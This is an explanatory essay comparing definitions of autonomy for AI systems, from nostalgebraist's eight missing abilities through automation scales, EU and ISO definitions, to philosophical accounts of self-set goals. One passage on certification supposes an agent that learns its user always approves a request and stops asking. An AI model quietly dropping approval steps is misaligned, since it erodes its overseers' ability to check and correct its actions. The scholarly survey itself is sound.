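# What autonomy means for an AI system: candidate names, definitions and their components

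## The eight abilities that prompted the search for a name

People who call an AI system autonomous may mean that it works without human involvement, that it sets its own goals, that it holds to one goal over a long period, or that it keeps learning as it works. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs for years with nobody attending to it, but its owner chooses the temperature and it learns nothing. *What is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the terminology of autonomy and agency "deeply confused and confusing" and says it makes people talk past one another.

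In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, started with a set of abilities and looked for a name for them. His post, *autonomy: the missing AGI ingredient?*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. Nostalgebraist listed eight things that he would expect any AGI to do and that machine learning models of the time generally did not do. He proposed calling the group "autonomy" but admitted that the name might not be ideal, and readers suggested others.

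### The parts of a language model system

The list uses the term "agent" without defining it. An agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts on it. It doesn't need goals of its own, so a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent.

Engineers first train a machine learning model, then put it to use. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, in which the program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. During operation, also called inference or deployment, the weights normally stay the same.

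A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. A system built on one can hold information in three places. The weights hold what the model learned in training. The context window, which is limited in length, holds the text the model is processing, such as a question and the conversation before it. External memory consists of stored files or databases, which affect an answer only when their contents enter the context window. The software that retrieves those contents is part of the scaffold, the program around a model that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and store notes.

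Suppose a user tells an assistant about a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a recipe in a new conversation on Tuesday. The context window starts empty and the model's weights have not changed, so the assistant can take the allergy into account only if the scaffold saved a note on Monday and loads it on Tuesday. Online learning means a lasting change in a system's behaviour, caused by its own experience while in use. By that definition, the assistant with the note has learned something, even though the model inside it has not.

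### The 2022 list

Three of the eight abilities concern memory. Nostalgebraist wrote that an AGI should operate over long intervals relative to its sensory bandwidth, the rate at which it takes in information. His example was months or years of video at about 30 frames per second. A year of such video is about 946 million frames, so a system with limited working memory has to store most of its past elsewhere or lose it. An AGI should also remember specific experiences from months or years ago when they are relevant to the present. Finally, it should keep or forget information and skills in a way that serves its goals, so that what it forgets is unusually unlikely to be useful later.

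One reader doubted the part about forgetting, since a designer may do well to have the system remember everything if memory is cheap. That seems right, but a system that stores everything still has to find the relevant item among hundreds of millions, which is another way of describing the ability to remember what matters now.

Three more abilities concern updating. The system should re-evaluate things that happened years ago in the light of evidence from the last hour. It should adjust its picture of the world continually during operation. For example, when it learns that a war has ended, it should act as though the war is over, in every context and every medium. This is a demanding requirement. A system that answers questions about the war correctly but still plans shipments around the old front line has not met it.

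Nostalgebraist allowed for some slowness. The system could occasionally forget the new fact while it adapts, as long as it acts prudently on the most important implications. It could also need downtime to retrain, as humans need sleep, but less than one second for each second of running, and ideally much less.

The last updating ability is stability. A system that changes itself should very rarely lose a lot of knowledge or skill in the process. Large models often suddenly get worse partway through training, for instance after a gradient spike (an abnormally large correction to the weights). A system that updates its own weights by gradient descent while it works would have to avoid such spikes or make them harmless.

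The seventh ability is awareness of context. An AGI that is playing a video game should not forget its situation and goals in the world outside the game. It may get absorbed, as people do, but at least some of the time it needs to be able to stop and do something else when its larger goals require it. The eighth is stability of high-level goals. If someone moves the system to a room that looks very different, it should not conclude that its task has changed and drop everything it was trying to do.

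Nostalgebraist did not sort the list in this way. He was unsure how closely the properties were related, and wrote only that they "feel like a cluster in my mind". The groups do overlap, since goals also come into the entries on forgetting and on the video game. The list doesn't require a system to work without human supervision or specify where its goals come from, which is more surprising given the name he chose.

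### "Modeling static distributions"

In 2022, models mostly lacked the eight abilities, and engineers mostly did not ask for them. Training did not encourage them, some designs ruled them out, and benchmarks for them were missing or immature. Nostalgebraist called what models did well instead "modeling static distributions".

A probability distribution over texts or pictures assigns a likelihood to every possible text or picture. Engineers collect many real examples, treat them as samples from one such distribution, and train a model to reproduce it as closely as possible. The distribution does not change over time. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, probably learned that an American article dated 1956 will not mention "President Clinton". But that fact concerns the dates on documents and is unrelated to the time that passes while the model is running. GPT-3's training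 did not encourage it to adapt quickly to facts that soon go out of date.

The weights, which took up many gigabytes, served as these models' long-term store, and the much smaller context window served as their short-term one. In operation, nothing could move from the context window into the weights, and whatever dropped out of the window was lost. Engineers could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new material, but the model could not fine-tune itself. GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, kept no memory of users' earlier requests. According to nostalgebraist, such a model also had no goal beyond representing the distribution. An inner process with other goals might develop in principle, but nobody was encouraging one, and he thought that waiting for one would be an inefficient and uncontrollable way to get autonomy.

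Critics of machine learning cited the missing abilities as defects. Nostalgebraist answered that engineers had not trained the models for these abilities, and often deployed the models in ways that made them impossible, so asking whether such a model displays autonomy "doesn't really make sense". He therefore called the lack of autonomy "more like a category mistake than a flaw". A category mistake applies a description to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs.

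He also criticized the enthusiasts. Some expected autonomy to emerge as a by-product of larger models, which he thought very inefficient when training for it directly was largely untried. Others cited the rapid progress of image and text generators, then pointed vaguely to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error for reward. But while the generators were producing professional-quality illustration, reinforcement learning had achieved only some of the eight abilities, and only in toy worlds such as video games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played with frozen weights. Researchers usually trained a system to its peak performance and stopped. They seldom asked it to learn one thing after another while keeping the earlier ones, let alone to keep them because they served a longer-term goal.

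The category argument works for a bare model that answers one request and halts, but it is much weaker for a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold can store memory in files and a goal in a standing instruction, so whether the whole system remembers last month or sticks to its task becomes a question of fact.

*Cyborgism* (2023), a later forum post that links to nostalgebraist's, gives a similar picture of the GPT models of that period before they were trained to follow instructions. All of a model's working memory had to be in the prompt. Long texts drifted, partly because the context window was finite and partly because each word the model produced became evidence for the next, so one wrong answer made further wrong answers more likely. *Cyborgism* goes further than the category argument and treats these traits as strengths. Its argument is that a model that starts afresh each time cannot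 settle into a fixed pattern, and a human partner can supply the continuity and the goals.

All of this describes models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since put many models inside scaffolds that store notes and carry on long tasks, so "stateless", nostalgebraist's word for GPT-3 in operation, no longer fits many of the systems in use. The description of training and operation as separate stages has held up better. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) wrote that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that when a model does not suit its environment, human experts have to build a new one from new data. They argued that a bigger training set will not solve this, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases that the model has not seen. Fine-tuning helps, but it takes a lot of human effort and is not guaranteed to work.

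Dupoux and colleagues were proposing an architecture that would learn while operating, so they had reason to draw the contrast sharply. Their "nothing" is more accurate for the weights than for a system with external memory. They also gave "autonomous" another sense, using "autonomous learning" to mean learning that does not depend on experts to select the data and devise the training recipes.

### Two opposite forecasts

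If engineers had hardly tried to build the eight abilities, the speed of progress elsewhere was a poor guide to how soon AI would have them. Nostalgebraist saw two possibilities. Autonomy might require very different methods, so that progress with the existing ones would bring nobody closer to it, and AGI would come later than a general impression of rapid progress suggested. Or a few simple tricks that nobody had tried might be enough to produce autonomy, and AGI would come sooner than if autonomy had to emerge by accident.

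He cited images and text as precedents for the optimistic forecast. Both had looked like deep problems that would need very complex methods, until convolutional networks for images and transformers for text made them tractable with simple tricks and scale. He added that this might be the wrong comparison, and he did not choose between the two forecasts.

One reader, who placed himself firmly among the enthusiasts, argued that the hard part is real intelligence and that adding autonomy to it would be "a trivial and obvious modification". He noted that chatbots of the time failed when a user asked for today's date, but that it is not hard to build one that knows the date or reads the news every morning. The date example gives his claim less support than he wanted, because supplying a date only puts one fact into the context window, whereas the war example requires a system to carry a new fact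 through everything it does.

Another reader thought researchers could reach almost any target once they had a score to aim at, so he suggested some. One was playing NetHack, a dungeon game that shows the player a lot of information, most of it irrelevant but some of it vital. He also proposed holding a long conversation while keeping up a consistent invented personality, writing a novel or computer program good enough to earn money, and making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The coffee test measures robotic handling at least as much as any of the eight abilities.

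### The replies and the other names

One reader asked whether people in AI safety should write publicly about what they believe to be the missing ingredient of AGI, and downvoted the post, calling its good reception remarkable. In a related exchange, another replied that nobody will solve alignment with a "phobia of infohazards" (information that is dangerous to spread), and that capable people were already working on such questions in public. *Cyborgism* later raised the same worry. It describes the differences between GPT models and humans as "missing pieces" of a powerful autonomous agent, and warns that researchers who fill them in are moving directly towards AI that could disempower humanity.

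One reader pointed out that reinforcement learning researchers already had a term for the problem, "lifelong learning", though he preferred nostalgebraist's framing because it made clearer what people want. The term covers memory and updating well enough, but it does not obviously cover a system that keeps its goals when it changes rooms. Another reader suggested "agency", in the strict sense of an agent acting in an environment. That sense is very broad, since it includes the robot vacuum cleaner, which has none of the eight abilities.

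The most elaborate suggestions came from a reader who thought "autonomy" was a decent name but not quite the right one. The reader did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that the list includes nothing about human supervision. The reader suggested "temporally coherent consequentialism in pursuit of persistent goals" and "long-term goal pursuit across varying tasks with online-learning of meta-strategies", but called them "first thoughts" and defined none of the terms. Both phrases centre on goals, whereas nostalgebraist's list is mostly about memory and updating, and only the second includes learning. A further reply suggested that the goals might be separable from the coherence over time.

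## Autonomy as operating without human involvement

Most engineers, regulators and legislators who call a system autonomous mean that it works with little or no human supervision. The 2022 list does not include this condition. Independence is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement, and it depends on the people around the system as well as on the system itself. If two companies run the same program and only one has an employee approve each step, the other company's copy is more independent.

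### Software agents and scales of automation

In a 1995 review of research on software agents, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined autonomous agents as those that work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. Later writers often repeated this definition.

The condition about intervention rules out only "direct" intervention, so people may build the agent, give it a task and check the result, as long as they don't step in while it works. The condition about control excludes programs whose every action is triggered from outside. A spelling checker that runs only when a word processor calls it would fail this condition, even though no human intervenes. Wooldridge and Jennings left open how much control is enough. They also listed goal-directed initiative as a separate property, "pro-activeness",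 so their definition of autonomy does not include it.

The goals in Wooldridge's 1999 definition are the designer's, since its agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares this definition with six others from computer science.

Engineers who studied how people work with machines had turned independence into a scale much earlier. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in their work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a simplified version in 2000. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level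 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human, at level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

Up to level 6, the scale's levels differ in how much the human can influence the action. From level 7, the human has no influence over it, and the levels differ mainly in how much the human finds out afterwards. The human's influence and knowledge can vary independently, since a system could ask for approval of every action and still hide most of what it knows.

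Parasuraman and his co-authors also argued that a system needs a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A radar system might collect and sort its data with no human help but leave every decision to an air traffic controller, so how autonomous it is depends on which function is meant.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the autonomy of an agent that runs on a language model as how far it is "designed to operate without user involvement". They adapted a definition from robotics, the ability to work for a protracted period without a human operator, in three ways. They dropped the time requirement, so an agent that finishes in ten seconds can be as autonomous as one that runs for a week. They added "designed to", which makes autonomy depend on what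 the developer built rather than on how often a user checks on it. They also replaced the human operator with a "user".

In their terminology, a user is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent has to consult the chatbot at every step, it has low autonomy by this definition, even if no human sees any of the exchange. User involvement is therefore a poor measure of human involvement when several agents work together. To find out whether a person is in control, one has to trace the requests back to a person.

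Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent, to show that the levels don't depend on ability. Its model can operate a computer through the ordinary screen interface, and it has tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. At each level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

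At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user asks, or completes a line of code. It acts only when invoked or given approval. Feng and colleagues give Microsoft Copilot as one example.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides it can skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

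At level 3, the user is a consultant and may not have that option. The agent plans and carries out the research, but it asks the user which areas of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it, comment on its findings and request changes, but can't edit its work directly.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it needs a password, or before it does something consequential. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference from level 3 with the format of the final report. A level 3 agent, whose user is a consultant, may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation.

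At level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's activity and can influence the agent only by pressing an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think such an agent may be justified if it works in a closed environment, or if the material is so complex that a user's intervention would introduce errors. Of the systems available in June 2025, they placed two at this level: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research.

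A level describes what the design requires of the user, but users may do less. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything without reading it. An agent with such a user is at level 4 by design but works much as it would at level 5.

### The calculator agent, and autonomy as a design decision

Many writers use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two and define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action, so that the word can apply to software.

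They then compare two agents. The first can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and processes large numbers of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The second has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy. If the developer gives the first agent a web browser and still leaves it unsupervised, its agency rises and its autonomy stays the same. If the developer stops the second agent from asking for feedback, its autonomy rises even though it has no new tools.

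Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its environment. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, and can let a much weaker one work alone on simple tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. It places control over autonomy in the harness, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions, because the harness can contain checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. A developer can therefore add or remove a checkpoint without changing the model's weights.

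Autonomy and capability are harder to keep apart when they are measured. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks and gives approvals and rejections, as a level 4 user would. The tester then adds consultation, then further kinds of involvement, until the agent reaches the threshold. The user role needed to reach it determines the agent's level.

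An agent that always waits for approval would fail the run without a user, so the test result depends partly on design, but it also depends on skill. An agent that never asks for anything but gets half the tasks wrong would also fail that run and receive a lower level, even though its design leaves the user no role. With easier tasks or a lower threshold, the same agent would reach level 5. The procedure therefore measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is useful to know but is not the property that Feng and colleagues defined.

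### Autonomy as one dimension of four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy similarly, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It is one of four dimensions they use to describe AI agents. They adapted its levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

At level 0 the system can do only what its principal, the person or group that directs it, dictates. At level 1 it can do a single task automatically, and the principal directly oversees the rest. At level 2 it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At level 3 it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions. At level 4 it does everything independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for other circumstances. At level 5 it does everything without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh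 and Gabriel consider level 5 undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited, and developers have reliably aligned it with what people want.

The other dimensions are efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Simulations matter least, environments that the agent can affect only through people matter more, and the physical world matters most. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing many subgoals. Agents at the top of the scale can also generate their own goals. Generality is the range of tasks that an agent can handle. To show how the dimensions combine, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, each from 0 to 5.

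| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old, but their ratings still show what the autonomy score leaves out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has the same score as a language model that can operate a computer, even though AlphaGo can affect only a game and the language model can send instructions to other software. AlphaGo's score of 3 is also debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute it to the people who start and end games, fix technical problems and ensure that the program follows tournament rules, but none of those people helps to choose a move. As with the radar system, the score depends on which function one is rating.

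Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes finer distinctions, treating autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one of five dimensions. The others are interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (logical consistency across memory, context and intent). Of nostalgebraist's eight abilities, those on updating would fall under learning, and those on memory and stable goals under temporal coherence or goal-directed behaviour, with none under autonomy.

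### Law and technical standards

Autonomy usually means independence in law, too. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with some capability to operate without human intervention. Under Article 3(1), an AI system also "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional and separate from autonomy.

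The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the autonomy condition as excluding systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input still qualifies if it generates the output itself. This threshold is very low, so even a chatbot that does nothing between prompts has some autonomy, as does nearly all other software.

The Act's definition closely follows the OECD's. In a 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD described autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" after humans have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. Because the wording is "learn or act", a system that acts alone but never learns still counts as autonomous. In this description, the system's independence also comes from humans, who delegate it.

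Engineering definitions tend to be explicit that people set the goals. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, lists several. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the autonomy of unmanned vehicles as their ability to sense, plan and act to achieve goals assigned by a human operator or another system. A forum of acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, called a system autonomous only if it can adapt to the situation and reach a predetermined goal without human control or detailed programming. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt objects that a machine would then stop being autonomous as soon as a safety function failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped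 being safe.

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is a widely used standard from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and the European standards bodies adopted it without modification in June 2023. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. The other definitions do not require this ability. A self-driving car that takes a passenger to the requested address without help would not be autonomous in this sense, since it changes neither its goal nor its domain. Nor would one of Feng and colleagues' level 5 agents that kept to its user's request.

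ISO/IEC uses "automated" for what others call autonomous, and applies it to a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The EU AI Act describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy, while the ISO/IEC standard refers to "varying levels of automation". The two texts cover much the same range of systems, but calling a product "autonomous" is a modest claim under the Act and a very strong one under the standard. The standard also defines continuous learning separately, as ongoing training during operation, so even its stronger sense of autonomy does not by definition include learning.

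bidt points out that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts those with predetermined goals, and asks how a system could choose its "own" goal and how that goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system. The standard itself makes the difficulty sharper, because it defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for a set of human-defined objectives. An AI system that changed its goal would have to remain, in some sense, within objectives that people had defined.

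Standards bodies have not settled on the ISO/IEC meaning, either. In a draft vocabulary for new forms of aviation, the British standards body, BSI (2024), defined autonomy by a scale that describes "the level of human oversight and control of the system". This scale again describes independence, whereas ISO/IEC's definition concerns a different property, the origin of the system's goals.

### The thermostat and the payroll script

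A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and its owner has not touched it since choosing those numbers three years ago. A payroll script starts itself on the last day of every month, calculates the wages and sends the payments, and the clerk who wrote it has left the company. Nobody intervenes in either, so both rank near the top of the ten-level scale of automation. Both also arguably have some control over their own actions, because the thermostat's sensor and the script's calendar check determine what happens next.

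The thermostat could receive two different scores on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels. It performs a single automated task, which suggests level 1, but that is its only task and it needs no oversight, which suggests level 5. The scale for cars avoids this problem because all its levels refer to the same task, driving. For agents in general, the score depends on what counts as "all tasks", and autonomy partly overlaps with generality.

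Both systems meet almost none of the conditions on the 2022 list. The thermostat has no record of last winter. If the company closes its factory and the staff move to other employers, the script will keep paying them until someone changes the file. The two systems' purposes do stay constant, but only because nothing in either system could change them, and neither system represents a goal.

Conversely, an assistant with all eight abilities has very little independence if its developer makes it wait for a person's approval before every action. The eight abilities are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

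Most writers who define autonomy as independence would still not count a thermostat as an AI agent, because it fails some other condition. Feng and colleagues require an agent to include at least one AI model. The AI Act requires an AI system to infer how to generate its outputs, and recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. bidt notes that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, so it reserves "autonomous" for systems that have more complex tasks and whose behaviour nobody could explicitly program for every situation.

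### The reply that the definition is for oversight

Defenders of the definition can accept the thermostat's high score because they did not set out to describe a mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that agents in their sense need no human-like mental states. Their levels are meant to help people decide where and when a system needs oversight. An agent at level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a human override. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" for patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

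The thermostat's score is informative for this purpose. If the sensor sticks in January while the owner is abroad, nobody will notice before the pipes freeze. A mistake in the payroll script could go unnoticed in the same way and cost much more. How much an unnoticed mistake matters depends on the system's efficacy, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure efficacy separately.

The reply is a good one, I think, for a thermostat — but it is less convincing for agents that change as they work.

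Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute, should issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) in one environment. The developer would have to renew it after changing any of these.

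An agent that stores notes on its experience can start to behave differently even if its model, prompts, tools and environment stay the same. For example, it might learn that its user always approves a certain kind of request, and stop asking. The renewal rule, as Feng and colleagues describe it, would not clearly require the developer to have the agent retested. To judge how long a certificate could be trusted, an inspector would have to ask what the agent remembers and how its experience changes it, both questions from the 2022 list.

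Independence can also be a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents tested on whether they can earn their own money. The level 5 agent succeeds alone, while the level 4 agent succeeds only after a user gives approval with a single click. A safety framework that counts only unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the two pose similar risks.

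## Autonomy as choosing one's own goals

Many philosophers and some computer scientists use "autonomy" for goal origin, meaning whether a system's goals come from its designer, its user or the system itself. In this sense, an agent that works unsupervised for a year on a goal somebody else gave it is not highly autonomous, though it would be if autonomy meant independence. The ISO/IEC definition is consistent with this usage, since it requires an autonomous system to be able to change its own goal.

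### Kant's law and Frankfurt's desires

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Immanuel Kant held that a moral agent is autonomous when it determines the principles of its own actions, which philosophers call self-legislation. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) emphasizes the "self" and requires an autonomous agent's goals and values to come from within. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) argues from the idea of "law" that an agent adopting a rule for itself must be able to accept the same rule for anyone with the same reasons, because a law applies to everyone. The paper quotes the Kantian philosopher Alan Donagan, who called it "a vulgarity" to think that autonomy is the power to do as one likes.

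Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory depends on desires about desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a higher-order desire not to want cigarettes. On theories of this kind, people act autonomously when they act on desires they endorse, so a smoker who gives in to a craving he wishes he didn't have is not acting autonomously. A desire can meet this condition wherever it came from. A woman who got her love of music from her parents, and is glad of it, acts autonomously when she pursues music.

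In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) includes this kind of reflection in a set of conditions he considers sufficient for autonomy in any being, including a robot. He adds the ability to judge what is good or right, because a being could have desires about its desires without any view on their value. Endorsement concerns a single moment, while Michael Bratman's work addresses self-governance over time.

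### Goals generated from motivations

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy, which is deciding how to reach a goal, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. He also argued that autonomy is a relation. A courier robot may be autonomous from its dispatcher about the route but not about the address, and it may lose its freedom over the route in bad weather. In the slides for a later lecture, Castelfranchi (2011) described having one's own goals as the "complete/deep/true form" of autonomy.

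An agent with its own goals can still take on other people's. According to Castelfranchi, it does so only if it believes the new goal will serve a goal it already has, as when an employee writes a report because she wants to keep her salary. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that the agent must therefore have goals to begin with, and this principle does not explain where those initial goals come from.

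*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) builds up its definitions in three layers, using Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. An object is anything with a set of features and a set of possible actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. The goal may belong to somebody else, so the term "agent" covers much more than systems that perceive and act. For example, a cup is an object, but when someone fills it with coffee it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee.

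If every agent adopted its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals but are not themselves states of affairs. Greed, for example, may lead to the goal of robbing a bank, but it does not describe a particular situation in the world. They define an autonomous agent as an agent with at least one motivation.

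They illustrate this with a factory robot that has three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Its usual goal is to fit tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace its current goal with recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate a goal to pause. The cup cannot generate goals, so it is an agent but not an autonomous one.

The definition is precise, but the distinction between a motivation and a goal is less clear than it appears. The robot's hunger amounts to maintaining its power level, much as a thermostat maintains a temperature. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", which is true within their model because nothing in it produces them, but an engineer chose all three of the robot's motivations.

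In a later chapter, Luck, d'Inverno and Steve Munroe contrast this kind of autonomy with independence. They treat goal generation as all-or-nothing, setting aside possible degrees of it, while independence comes in degrees. An autonomous agent may depend heavily on others. For example, a man who decides to put in a new bathroom is still autonomous even if he needs a plumber. They suggest using independence as a practical approximation of autonomy because engineers can measure and adjust it. The approximation is rough, though, since the payroll script is almost completely independent but generates no goals.

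### Weak and strong autonomy

Yamada borrows the distinction between weak and strong autonomy from earlier work. Weak autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions on one's own judgement to pursue goals that others have defined. Strong autonomy is the ability to set one's own goals and values, act on them, and revise them when necessary.

In Yamada's account, a reactive system can perceive, remember, describe its situation and move. It has weak autonomy if it also has a function that selects actions by weighing what it perceives and remembers. Strong autonomy requires a further function that can rebuild the others, including the one that selects actions. A system trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed reward has only weak autonomy as long as it can't change its criterion for success, even if it finds clever new ways to earn that reward.

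The tyre-fitting robot is hard to classify. It generates the goal of recharging without instruction, which is more than choosing a means to tyre-fitting, but it cannot revise its three motivations. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a nearly identical case, in which a warehouse robot detects a low battery and goes to a charging station. Recharging is a subgoal that this robot needs to survive and continue its main tasks. The paper calls such goals "internal", as opposed to a passenger's choice of destination, but says that internal goals typically derive from the developers' criteria or arise as subgoals. A goal that forms inside a system can therefore still serve only what its developers wanted.

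According to recent accounts, current systems mostly have weak autonomy. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton say that for now people specify most of the goals, and AI agents are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They don't think this limit is inherent in agency, because animals and humans also change their ultimate goals. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal formulation as a key aspect of autonomy and describes current systems as driven by prompts, predefined objectives or reward functions.

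*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, defines five levels of autonomy, and a human owns the goal at all of them. As the level rises, the agent does more of the work of turning the goal into actions. At level 1 it only executes tasks. It forms tasks at level 2, breaks a goal into parts at level 3, and interprets the goal at levels 4 and 5. Interpretation gives the agent a lot of power, because the same instruction can lead to different goals in practice. An agent told to "make deliveries more reliable" could order more stock, drop a supplier or lengthen the promised delivery times.

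Writers don't always separate the origin of a system's goals from its independence. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a more autonomous system was freer from outside control and also generated more of its own goals and means. Because these varied together, the experiments can't show which of them people responded to. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reverses the usual vocabulary, calling a system merely autonomous if it pursues the goals it started with and an agent if it can develop new ones.

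### Actions that coherent reasons explain

Hooker and Kim define autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained, at least potentially, both by its physical causes, such as brain chemistry or electronic circuits, and by the agent's reasons for it, which don't have to be good ones. They reject the idea that having its own agenda is enough to make an agent autonomous. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, since nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about it first. A hiccup also has only physical causes, but a person who holds their breath to stop the hiccups does so for a reason.

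One argument is that an autonomous action cannot be unethical, because an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and reasons are coherent only if they satisfy ethical principles.

The third step is controversial. Suppose someone lies because deceiving people is convenient. If his reasons justify the lie for him, they justify it for everyone in the same position. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and he would gain nothing by lying. Hooker and Kim conclude that his reasons contradict themselves and so do not explain what he did. Not every lie fails this test. The office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank was hiding could accept that everyone in their position would lie, because their answers would give nothing away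 even if the police stopped believing them.

This seems too much to require of an explanation. "He lied because it was convenient" explains the lie even to a listener who thinks it was wrong. We can accept that the liar's policy would defeat itself if everyone followed it and still understand why he lied.

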